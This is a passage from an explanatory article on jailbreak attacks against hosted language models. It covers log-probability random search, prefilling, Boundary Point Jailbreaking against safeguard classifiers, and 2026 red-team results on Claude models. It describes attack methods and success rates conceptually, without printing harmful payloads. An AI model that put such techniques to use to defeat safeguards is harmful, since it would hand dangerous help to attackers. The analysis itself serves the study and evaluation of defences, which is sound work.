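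But a compliant first word doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that with very long suffixes, the model often opened with "Sure" and then answered an unrelated request, so the attack still needs a judge to read the full reply.

#### Restarts and self-transfer

A search that accepts only improvements can get stuck on a suffix that no small change improves. The program can then restart from a different suffix. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 steps per run and up to 10 restarts, or about 100,000 queries per request in the worst case, but one run was usually enough.

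They also used "self-transfer", starting the search for a hard request from a suffix that worked on an easier one. Both requests go to the same target, unlike in a transfer attack. With self-transfer, most requests to Llama 3 8B took fewer than 200 steps, and fewer than 10% took as many as 4,000. These counts leave out the search for the first suffix, which the attacker has to run only once.

Self-transfer fits Ball and colleagues' finding that a suffix can weaken refusal in general, whatever the request.

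### What the template did and what the search added

The main experiments used 50 AdvBench requests and counted an attack as successful only if the GPT-4 judge scored the reply 10 out of 10. The table shows the parts of the attack separately where the paper does. R2D2 is an open model that HarmBench's developers trained to resist GCG.

| Target | Template alone | With random search | With search and self-transfer |
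|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, custom template | 72% | – | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | – | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2, different template | 90% | 100% | – |

The template succeeded on every request to GPT-3.5 Turbo without a search, so its 100% success rate there didn't depend on log probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues had written and refined the template on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The template alone also succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna 13B and all requests to Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B.

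On the Llama models, by contrast, the template alone had a 0% success rate, and adding the search raised it to 100%.

On GPT-4o, the standard template also scored 0%, but the search barely helped there. Andriushchenko and colleagues had to write a new template, which scored 72% before any search. They used log probabilities to refine it by hand on one example, so some of that 72% also depends on access to log probabilities. R2D2 needed a different template too, probably because its training had taught it to refuse a request followed by a suffix.

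Templates that fail every time can therefore still differ in how well they work as starting points. Perhaps the template used on Llama made a compliant opening more likely, but not enough to show up in the replies, so the search could build on small increases in that probability.

None of the experiments ran the search without a template, so they don't show what log probabilities can achieve by themselves. The experiments also didn't test the same number of randomly changed suffixes without keeping the improvements. Best-of-N reached an 89% success rate on GPT-4o without any guidance, so part of the gain credited to the search could come from making many varied attempts. That is less likely on Llama 2, where self-transfer doubled the success rate just by giving the search a better starting point.

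#### How large the improvement was

The paper gives 59%, a figure from HarmBench, as the best earlier result on GPT-4 Turbo. But TAP had scored 84% in a similar test by Mehrotra and colleagues, using about 23 queries on average. Random search scored 12 percentage points higher than TAP, a difference of six requests, and was allowed far more queries.

On Llama 2 7B, random search with self-transfer succeeded on every request in a single run. The best earlier result was PAP's 92% with ten tries per request, and PAP reached only 46% with one try. But a run of random search could take up to 10,000 queries, so it isn't comparable to a PAP try. GCG, which had access to the weights, scored 54%, and TAP and PAIR scored 10% or less.

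The choice of judge matters less here than in many studies. For ten of the models, Andriushchenko and colleagues rescored the final attacks with three other judges. Llama 3 70B matched GPT-4 on every model, keyword matching gave success rates of 90–98%, and Llama Guard 2 gave 86–98%. Keyword matching is a weak check on this attack because the template steers the model away from its usual refusals, but Llama Guard 2 doesn't have that problem.

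#### Noise in the signal

OpenAI began returning log probabilities for its chat models in December 2023. In these experiments, the API returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, so the search worked only if "Sure" was among them. The template alone usually put it there.

Noise was a bigger problem. When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, the log probabilities varied between replies. A useless change can therefore score well by chance, and if the program keeps it, later changes that help may fail to beat that score. The noise slowed the search, but it still reached a 96% success rate.

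### Claude and prefilling

Andriushchenko and colleagues couldn't run the search on Claude without log probabilities, so they tried two other approaches.

One approach was to find a suffix using log probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4, then send it to Anthropic's Claude. This transfer attack needed no open weights, since GPT-4 is also a hosted model.

The other was prefilling, which lets a customer write the beginning of the model's reply for the model to continue. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping introductions, enforcing an output format and keeping a role-play character consistent. With prefilling, an attacker can directly write the agreeing opening that random search uses thousands of queries to make more likely.

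The table gives success rates for one attempt per request, according to GPT-4.

| Target | Template alone | Template and GPT-4 suffix | Prefilling alone | Template and prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 90% | 30% | 92% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% | 64% | 96% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% | 34% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 64% | 76% |
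| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 96% | 36% | 100% |

The suffix added nothing on Claude 2.0, because the template already worked 92% of the time, although the paper's summary lists that model as broken by "transfer from GPT-4". The suffix made a large difference on Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it never worked on Claude 3 Opus or Claude 2.1 in 100 attempts per request.

Prefilling easily jailbroke Claude 3 Opus. Within ten attempts per request, the template and prefilling together reached 100% success on every model in the table except Claude 2.1. That model reached 100% only after 100 attempts, and the figure is unreliable because GPT-4 gave full marks to some replies in which Claude 2.1 agreed to help and then repeated the template's blank placeholders.

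Claude 3 Opus evidently resisted mainly by refusing at the start of its reply, and it usually complied once the reply began with agreement. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) call this weakness shallow alignment, meaning that safety training mostly affects a model's opening words. In their tests, prefilling alone succeeded on 41% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 56% of requests to Qwen2.5 7B.

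### What the interfaces allow in late 2026

These attacks depended on features that the companies could change, and by late 2026 they had changed most of them.

#### Log probabilities

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, developers must not request log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so neither offers log probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", which implies that they can still return log probabilities when reasoning is off.

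The restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. According to a post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, no OpenAI reasoning model, including GPT-5, had returned log probabilities since then.

Log probabilities partly came back with GPT-5.1. In tests for another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers could get the log probability of the model's chosen token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Asking for two or more alternatives caused a server error on all of these except GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.4 later returned 20. Random search needs the alternatives because, when a model is about to refuse, the token it chooses is the start of the refusal and "Sure" is further down the list.

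Some older models still expose the log probabilities that the 2024 attack used. A developer in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that a request for 20 alternative tokens worked on GPT-4.1 nano, and OpenAI still listed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 among its API models in August 2026.

Google added log probabilities to Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform (*Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but later withdrew them from the Gemini 3 models. The preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro returned log probabilities at first, and then the requests began to fail, as developers reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. When a user asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that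 this was intended. The reply doesn't establish what Gemini 4 returns. Reports about Gemini 2.5 conflict. J_Kvt could still get log probabilities from 2.5 Flash, but a developer in the other thread wrote that they had stopped working on 2.5 as well.

Claude still doesn't return log probabilities. Developers can call Claude through OpenAI's software library, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the API ignores any request for them.

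#### Logit bias

The logit bias setting lets a customer make chosen tokens more or less likely. A model computes a score, called a logit, for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. The setting adds a number b to a chosen token's score before the conversion.

This used to let an attacker find the probability of a token that was too unlikely to appear in the API's list. A large b would lift the token into the list, and the attacker could then work backwards. If p is the token's true probability and p′ the one the API reports, then

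log[p / (1 − p)] = log[p′ / (1 − p′)] − b

*PAL* and RAL, its version without a surrogate, relied on logit bias. By the time Andriushchenko and colleagues published, OpenAI had changed the setting so that it no longer affected the reported log probabilities. This stopped the technique from working, although customers could still use logit bias to steer a reply. The random search that Andriushchenko and colleagues ran didn't need logit bias.

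Support has been inconsistent since. A developer's test in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found that gpt-5-chat-latest, a non-reasoning version of GPT-5, accepted logit bias but didn't return log probabilities. *Using GPT-6* doesn't list logit bias among the unsupported settings, so it's unclear whether those models accept it. Anthropic's API ignores logit bias.

#### Prefilling

Anthropic first removed prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5 reject any request that uses prefilling, according to Anthropic's migration guide. Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, can also return an error for such requests.

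Going through another cloud provider doesn't avoid the restriction. No Claude model from 4.6 onwards supports prefilling on Anthropic's, Amazon's or Google's platform, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog for a tool that builds AI agents. OpenAI's API didn't offer prefilling when Yeo and colleagues ran their tests in 2025.

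It isn't clear that the companies made these changes to stop jailbreaks. Anthropic's release notes give no reason for dropping prefilling, and the reply on Google's forum gives none for withdrawing log probabilities. The only reason given in OpenAI's error message is that reasoning models don't support log probabilities. Both features fit badly with models that reason before they answer. In these models, the first visible word depends on a long passage of hidden reasoning that can differ each time, so its log probability would be a much noisier guide for a search, even if the API returned it.

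### How far the 2024 results still apply

An attacker can't run the log-probability search on Claude, Gemini 3.x, or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Prefilling no longer works on Claude models from 4.6 onwards. Anthropic has also retired several of the models on which the experiments reached 100% success, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, Claude 3 Opus in January 2026 and Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026.

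Attackers can still run the search on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as long as OpenAI keeps them available, and perhaps on the smaller GPT-6 models with reasoning off. Nobody can withdraw log probabilities or prefilling from an open-weight model, because whoever runs it controls the whole computation.

Yeo and colleagues tested the attack on slightly newer models, using 100 JailbreakBench requests, a limit of 200 steps and GPT-4.1 as the judge. It succeeded on 99% of requests to Qwen2.5 7B, 90% to Llama 3.1 8B and 63% to GPT-4.1-mini. All three models had refused every unmodified request. But the other two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, PAIR and DeepInception, succeeded more often, at 98% and 86%, and neither needs log probabilities. The study doesn't show how much of the success came from the template and how much from the search.

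Simple defences also reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4.1-mini. Reminding the model of its safety rules cut the rate from 63% to 36%, and showing it examples of refusals cut the rate to 12%. When Yeo and colleagues trained the model to work out the intent behind a request before answering, the attack never succeeded. The same training was less effective on Qwen2.5 7B, where the attack still worked on 49% of requests.

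Restricting the interface doesn't affect templates, which need only text. Attackers can also still try a suffix found on an older model against a new one, though it may well fail. The template accounted for all of the success on GPT-3.5 Turbo and most of it on GPT-4o, so a provider that removes log probabilities prevents the search but leaves attackers with much of what worked on those two models.

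The R2D2 results also show the risk of testing a model only with the attack it was trained against. In HarmBench's evaluation, that attack, GCG, succeeded on 6% of requests to R2D2, which would have made the model look nearly secure, but TAP succeeded on 61%. Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the template to suit the model and reached 90% before running any search.

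## Can a search succeed when the only feedback is allowed or blocked?

A provider that withholds log probabilities still sends back text. But when a safeguard classifier blocks a request, the attacker gets the same notice whether the attempt nearly worked or had no chance.

### How safeguard classifiers work

The best-documented examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Sharma, Tong et al., *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. A language model uses the rules to write many harmless and harmful examples, and the researchers train the classifiers on them. They also add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks so that the classifiers learn to recognise disguised harmful requests.

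The 2025 system had an input classifier that checked the request and an output classifier that checked the reply as the model wrote it. After each token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the reply off.

A strict threshold also blocks harmless requests. The first classifier prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, and the model still refused more than 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers.

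Attackers got around this design by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or by having the model reply in coded language that looks innocent without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. To save computation, their newest system first screens all traffic with a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system flags 0.05%.

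### What human attackers managed

Anthropic has paid people to attack these systems since 2024. In the first bug bounty, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of the strict prototype, defined as one method that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of their 113 reports achieved that. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that scored higher because of their length.

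The defence did less well in a public demo in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the demo and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants also received automatic grading of whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack.

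Cunningham and colleagues report later rounds against four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the test questions.

| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
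| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Two stages with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The trend is encouraging, but the vulnerability counts are small. If the newest system were exactly as easy to break as the oldest, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The count of zero for the third system covers only the bounty programme. According to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system with "substantial effort and automated tools".

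### How much one bit can tell an attacker

A reply of "allowed" or "blocked" carries at most one bit of information, and usually much less. If p is the chance that an attempt gets through, the average information in the answer is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An allowed-or-blocked response gives an attacker one bit of information when the query has a 50% chance of being allowed. When the chance is 0.1%, the response gives about 0.011 bits on average, because the attacker could almost always have guessed it. A good classifier blocks almost every close variation of a seriously harmful request, so an attacker who changes a few words and tries again learns almost nothing.

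Researchers who attack image classifiers faced a similar problem. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Brendel, Rauber and Bethge considered an attacker who sees only the classifier's label for an image. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong. It takes small random steps towards the picture the attacker wants to disguise and keeps a step only if the label is still wrong. The search follows the decision boundary, the line between images the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. It ends with a picture that looks almost unchanged to a person but still fools the classifier. On standard vision tasks, its changes were about as small as those from attacks with access to gradients.

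One bit per query is enough to attack an image classifier because the attacker can measure progress without the classifier. The attacker wants a mislabeled image close to the original and can calculate the distance between the two directly. The queries are needed only to check that the label is still wrong.

(The term "decision-based" varies a little. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) also applies it to transfer attacks, while the jailbreak researchers discussed next reserve it for attacks without a surrogate.)

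An attacker looking for text that gets a harmful request past a safeguard classifier has no such distance to reduce, because the text can be as strange as the attacker likes. Success depends only on whether the classifier lets the request through, and at the start it blocks every attempt.

### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published a search method that can work with only allowed-or-blocked feedback. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, BPJ, that looks for an adversarial prefix, which works like an adversarial suffix but goes before the request. The program randomly changes a set of candidate prefixes and keeps the ones that do best, much as random search does with log probabilities. The difficulty is telling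 which prefixes do best. Davies and colleagues withheld parts of the method to make misuse harder, but two published ideas explain why it can work.

#### Easier goals

The first idea is to start with goals that the classifier doesn't always block and make them harder as the prefixes improve, ending with the harmful request itself.

This matters because selection can only improve a group whose members differ. Suppose the program has ten candidates and the classifier blocks all of them. Whichever five it keeps, the average success rate stays at zero. Now suppose that on an easier goal, five candidates succeed 30% of the time and five succeed 50% of the time. Keeping the better five raises the average from 40% to 50%. The general rule comes from a result in evolutionary biology called the Price equation:

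gain from selection ∝ Cov(f, w)

Here f is a candidate's success rate and w is the weight that selection gives it. Their covariance, Cov, measures how much they vary together. If every candidate has the same f, the covariance is zero and the search moves at random. This happens when the goal is too hard or too easy, so useful goals lie in between.

Progress on easier goals helps only if it carries over to the real one. A prefix could do well on an easy goal by exploiting something the real request lacks. Davies and colleagues argue that such prefixes fall behind more robust ones as the goals get harder. Their proofs depend on simplifying assumptions, such as an infinitely large set of candidates, and they present the theory as a way to understand what drives progress, not as a guarantee that the attack will succeed.

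#### Informative test cases

Each goal has many possible test cases, but most can't distinguish two similar prefixes, because the classifier blocks both or allows both. BPJ concentrates on the "boundary points" it is named after, which are cases that some of the current candidates pass and others fail.

If a share Z of all test cases can distinguish between the candidates, the chance that k randomly chosen cases include none of those cases is (1 − Z)^k. With Z at 1% and k at 50, that chance is about 60%, so most rounds of testing would use 50 queries without showing the attacker which candidate is better. Davies and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, leaving out the uninformative cases doesn't change how the candidates rank.

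The program also uses queries to find informative cases, so the proof alone doesn't show that the idea saves any overall. The evidence that it does comes from an experiment in which Davies and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to act as a classifier and attacked it using only its verdicts. BPJ needed roughly 25,000 to 30,000 queries. A version with the easier goals but without the selected test cases took about five times as long, and trying random prefixes, in the style of Best-of-N, never worked.

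The search used a single HarmBench question, but as it went on, the prefixes also became better at getting the other HarmBench questions past the classifier. Davies and colleagues don't know why prefixes generalise so readily. An attacker can therefore use one long search to get answers to many questions, whereas PAIR and TAP start again with every request.

### Results against deployed classifiers

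Davies and colleagues then attacked two systems in commercial use in November 2025: the Constitutional Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 against biological misuse, and the classifier that screens biology requests to GPT-5. They tested the finished prefixes on questions that the search hadn't used, and scored the answers with a rubric that checks for specific technical details.

| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
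|---|---|---|
| Queries for the search | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the search | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 attempts | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average with follow-up prompting | 68% | not reported |
| Best score with follow-up prompting | 80.4% | not reported |

Follow-up prompting means simple steps such as asking again for a fuller answer. The average of 25.5% leaves out attempts that returned nothing, so an attacker's typical attempt against Claude would have scored lower. The table can't show which company had the better classifier, because each system was tested on different questions.

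Still, these are serious breaches. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, and that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against these classifiers. A single search used more than twice as many queries as all 339 people in the public demo, and each query cost about a twentieth of a cent. A record of withstanding several hundred thousand human attempts is much less reassuring against attackers who can automate their attempts at that price.

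The classifier that BPJ beat was probably not the newest design in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison. They began testing the newest design on live traffic on 1 December 2025, four days after the date Davies and colleagues give for the version they attacked.

### What the attack needed

The $330 covers one run of a finished program. Davies and colleagues spent months developing it, and even a small team can work thousands of hours in that time, so the total human effort may not have been far below the demo's 3,700 hours. Once built, however, the program can be reused. Outsiders can't easily reproduce it, though. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. Davies and colleagues also watched experienced engineers try to build it from the public paper alone and concluded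 that this would take substantial further research.

BPJ only got requests past the classifiers. Davies and colleagues used a simple human-written jailbreak to stop the main models, Claude and GPT-5, from refusing. They consider this the easy part, which fits the high success rates of templates and Best-of-N on models without classifiers. Still, the complete attack was not fully automatic, and it would have been harder against a model that refused more reliably.

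The accounts were also exempt from bans. A search that triggers hundreds of thousands of blocks would probably get an ordinary account banned long before it finished.

Finally, the method assumes that a classifier always gives the same text the same verdict. Davies and colleagues didn't test classifiers with a large random element. Random verdicts would presumably slow the search, as noisy log probabilities slowed random search on GPT-4 Turbo, but they would also make the classifier less consistent for other users.

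Davies and colleagues told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing. Both reproduced it and had developed defences specifically against it by February 2026.

### Later tests in 2026

Those defences didn't make Anthropic's classifiers resistant to the prefixes themselves. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) describes how Anthropic ran BPJ against its own deployed classifiers. One search produced 135 prefixes, which the researchers tried with 25 harmful biology requests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The latest classifier let through at least 23 of the 25 exchanges (92–100%) on each model.

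This doesn't necessarily mean that the new defences failed. Davies and colleagues had recommended watching for suspicious patterns across many queries, and a test that scores one exchange at a time can't measure that kind of defence. The 92–100% figure is also not an attack success rate, because an exchange in which Claude itself refused would presumably still count as getting past the classifier.

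Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a jailbreak makes the model less capable, an effect called the jailbreak tax. Earlier ways around the classifiers did. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that broke up requests and disguised the replies, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A developer might therefore hope that anyone who got past the classifier would receive poor answers.

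Across five benchmarks, BPJ lowered the three models' performance by less than 5%, probably because the prefix leaves the question unchanged and the model can ignore it. The closest alternative, a prompt injection aimed at the classifier, got 84% of exchanges through on two of the models and lowered performance by 10–14%. Elaborate ciphers got 52–92% through but lowered performance by about a third. On Sonnet 4.5, the prefixes that evaded the classifier best did no more damage to the model's answers than the weaker ones. The benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, so they are only a proxy for the long practical answers that a real attacker would want.

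A developer can also make a classifier stricter. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin of its cybersecurity classifiers, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Harmful requests then lie further from the boundary, which should make a search like BPJ's longer, though there is still a boundary to find. The stricter classifiers also block more legitimate security work.

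Tests of complete systems in July 2026 gave mixed results. On 10 July, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a UK agency had found universal jailbreaks that unlocked GPT-5.6's dangerous cyber capabilities. On 29 July, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held, but breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. OpenAI may have fixed the weaknesses between the two tests, or the UK agency may have been the stronger attacker.

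## How well do query-only attacks work on today's hosted models?

In the 2023 and 2024 experiments, TAP jailbroke GPT-4o on 94% of requests and Claude 3 Opus on 60%. Against three Claude models from 2026 (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1), it succeeded on only 5–9%. The newer results are from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a paper from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I).

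### Four attacks on three Claude models

Franco used 7,826 requests in ten categories, including fraud, hate speech, cybersecurity and child safety. The attacks used only the text the API returned. An uncensored open-weight Qwen model wrote the prompts, serving as an attacker model rather than a surrogate.

TAP had a branching factor of 3, a width of 4 and a depth of 3, which allows at most 24 target queries per request. PAIR ran eight streams of up to 12 rounds each, or at most 96 queries. PAP used persuasion to rewrite each request once, without feedback. The static attacks applied one of six fixed disguises, such as encoding the text or splitting it into pieces.

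When the scorer guiding a search marked a reply as a success, five judge models from five companies graded that reply. The reply counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of them rated it harmful.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| PAP (one-shot persuasion) | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

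Static attacks, which use fixed disguises, have almost stopped working on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The last row gives the success rate per attempt, and each request had six attempts, one for each disguise. Even if every success was on a different request, the attacks would have broken only 1.0% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

PAIR covered 38 of the 55 subcategories on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5, where a software fault stopped the run. Franco abandoned the Fable 5.1 run because of its cost. The 4.70% on Fable 5 leaves out the requests that PAIR never tried, so a full run could have raised or lowered it. The study calls this percentage a lower bound, but only the number of jailbreaks is one.

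PAIR's incomplete coverage also makes it look weaker than TAP. In the three categories it seems to have finished on Fable 5, PAIR produced 156 confirmed jailbreaks and TAP produced 117, although PAIR was allowed four times as many queries.

#### Weak spots

Success rates varied widely by subject. With TAP and PAP combined, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded most often for phishing and ransomware (26.7%) and exploit development (21.9%). Success rates for these subjects were at or near zero on both Fable models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often for psychological manipulation (45.6%), and attacks on Fable 5 for misinformation (21.7%).

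Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, was the easiest to jailbreak overall. Its combined rate was 8.19%, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5. However, TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1.

#### Early successes

Slightly more than half of TAP's successful attacks needed little refinement. They came in the first round, which sends at most three of the 24 prompts. That round produced 247 of 477 successes on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1. These totals differ from the numbers of confirmed jailbreaks, and the study doesn't explain why.

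Franco concludes that adaptive attacks are the main remaining danger, because they can rewrite a prompt after a refusal. But about half of TAP's success came from a few good first-round prompts, which, like PAIR's, don't draw on any replies.

This doesn't make the later rounds useless. They work only on requests that have survived the earlier ones, which are harder on average.

#### A different attacker model

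The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is seriously flawed because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer Qwen model to write the prompts. PAP's success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, but some of that rise could be due to better prompts.

The study argues that a stronger attacker model should help all attacks about equally, but TAP's success rate rose much less than PAP's. Tan and colleagues' results count against the assumption of roughly equal help, because replacing Mixtral with Vicuna cut TAP's success rate by 44 points and JSB's by only eight.

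A stronger attacker shouldn't make any category safer, yet child safety improved under TAP. This shows that the target changed as well as the attacker, but not how much of PAP's gain was due to the attacker. Franco says that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer Qwen model would settle that question, and that nobody has done it. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 doesn't have this problem, because both faced the same attacker model.

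### When the model gives no reply

Fable 5 often returned an empty reply. Empty replies can't be harmful, so returning them more often lowers a model's attack success rate. Franco therefore also calculated the rates using only the attempts that got a non-empty reply.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP success when there was a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
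| PAP success when there was a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Under TAP, the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 almost disappears, and Fable 5's advantage seems to come mostly from not replying. Under PAP, the three models still differ widely.

The adjusted rates are hard to compare across models because each model replied to a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 did not reply to the most blatant prompts, the ones it answered were not comparable to those Opus 4.8 answered. An attacker also gains nothing when a model doesn't reply, so the unadjusted rates better measure how well the whole system resisted attack.

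Franco interprets an empty reply as the model declining to engage, but a safeguard classifier could also have stopped the response. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that the Fable models have additional safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and that these blocked fewer legitimate requests on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5 at launch. That fits the rise in replies from 56.1% to 76.4%.

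It also fits the cybersecurity results, where TAP succeeded on 11.4% of requests to Opus 4.8 and on about 1% or less for the Fable models. But only about 9% of the requests concern cybersecurity, so cybersecurity classifiers can't account for most of Fable 5's non-responses unless they also blocked many requests on other subjects.

### How much the judges matter

Franco reports the share of apparent successes that the panel confirmed. Readers can use this share to estimate the success rates the study would have reported if it had relied on the search's own scorer.

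| Target and attack | Scorer alone | At least four of five judges |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, PAIR | about 49% | 7.66% |
| Opus 4.8, TAP | about 16% | 8.52% |
| Fable 5, PAIR | about 16% | 4.70% |
| Fable 5, TAP | about 8% | 5.02% |
| Fable 5.1, TAP | about 9% | 8.75% |

If the scorer alone had judged the attacks, PAIR would have had a 49% success rate on Opus 4.8, almost the same as the 48% that Chao and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023. The panel rejected more than five in six of the Opus 4.8 successes.

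PAIR's larger budget probably made this worse, since it had up to 96 chances to get a false positive from the scorer, compared with only 24 for TAP. With a stricter scorer, PAIR might have kept searching and found more real jailbreaks on Opus 4.8.

The two rounds of testing also used different scorers. The new attacker model scored TAP's attempts on Fable 5.1, which may explain why the panel confirmed 93.8% of those successes.

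Gemini 3.8 Flash was the strictest of the five judges, accepting 20.0% of the replies it graded, while the other four accepted between 58.3% and 66.5%. A confirmed jailbreak therefore usually needed all four of the others to agree. Requiring Gemini's agreement as well cuts the combined TAP and PAP rates to 1.37% for Opus 4.8, 0.82% for Fable 5 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1.

Fable 5 had the lowest rate no matter how many judges had to agree. The order of the other two is less certain, because Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when only one or two judges had to agree.

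An earlier version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority vote of three judges. It reported that the strongest attack broke Opus 4.8 on more than 11% of requests, compared with 8.52% in the current version. One of the three judges accepted at least 99% of replies, so a reply almost always needed only one more vote to count as a successful attack.

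Even the stricter figures have had little human checking. Franco read a small sample of replies to PAP prompts that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing but usually went on to give the requested information, so a judge who read only the opening would get them wrong. The panel also judged only replies that the scorer had accepted, so the study doesn't measure how many jailbreaks the scorer missed.

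### The search for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* measures how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested each model in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

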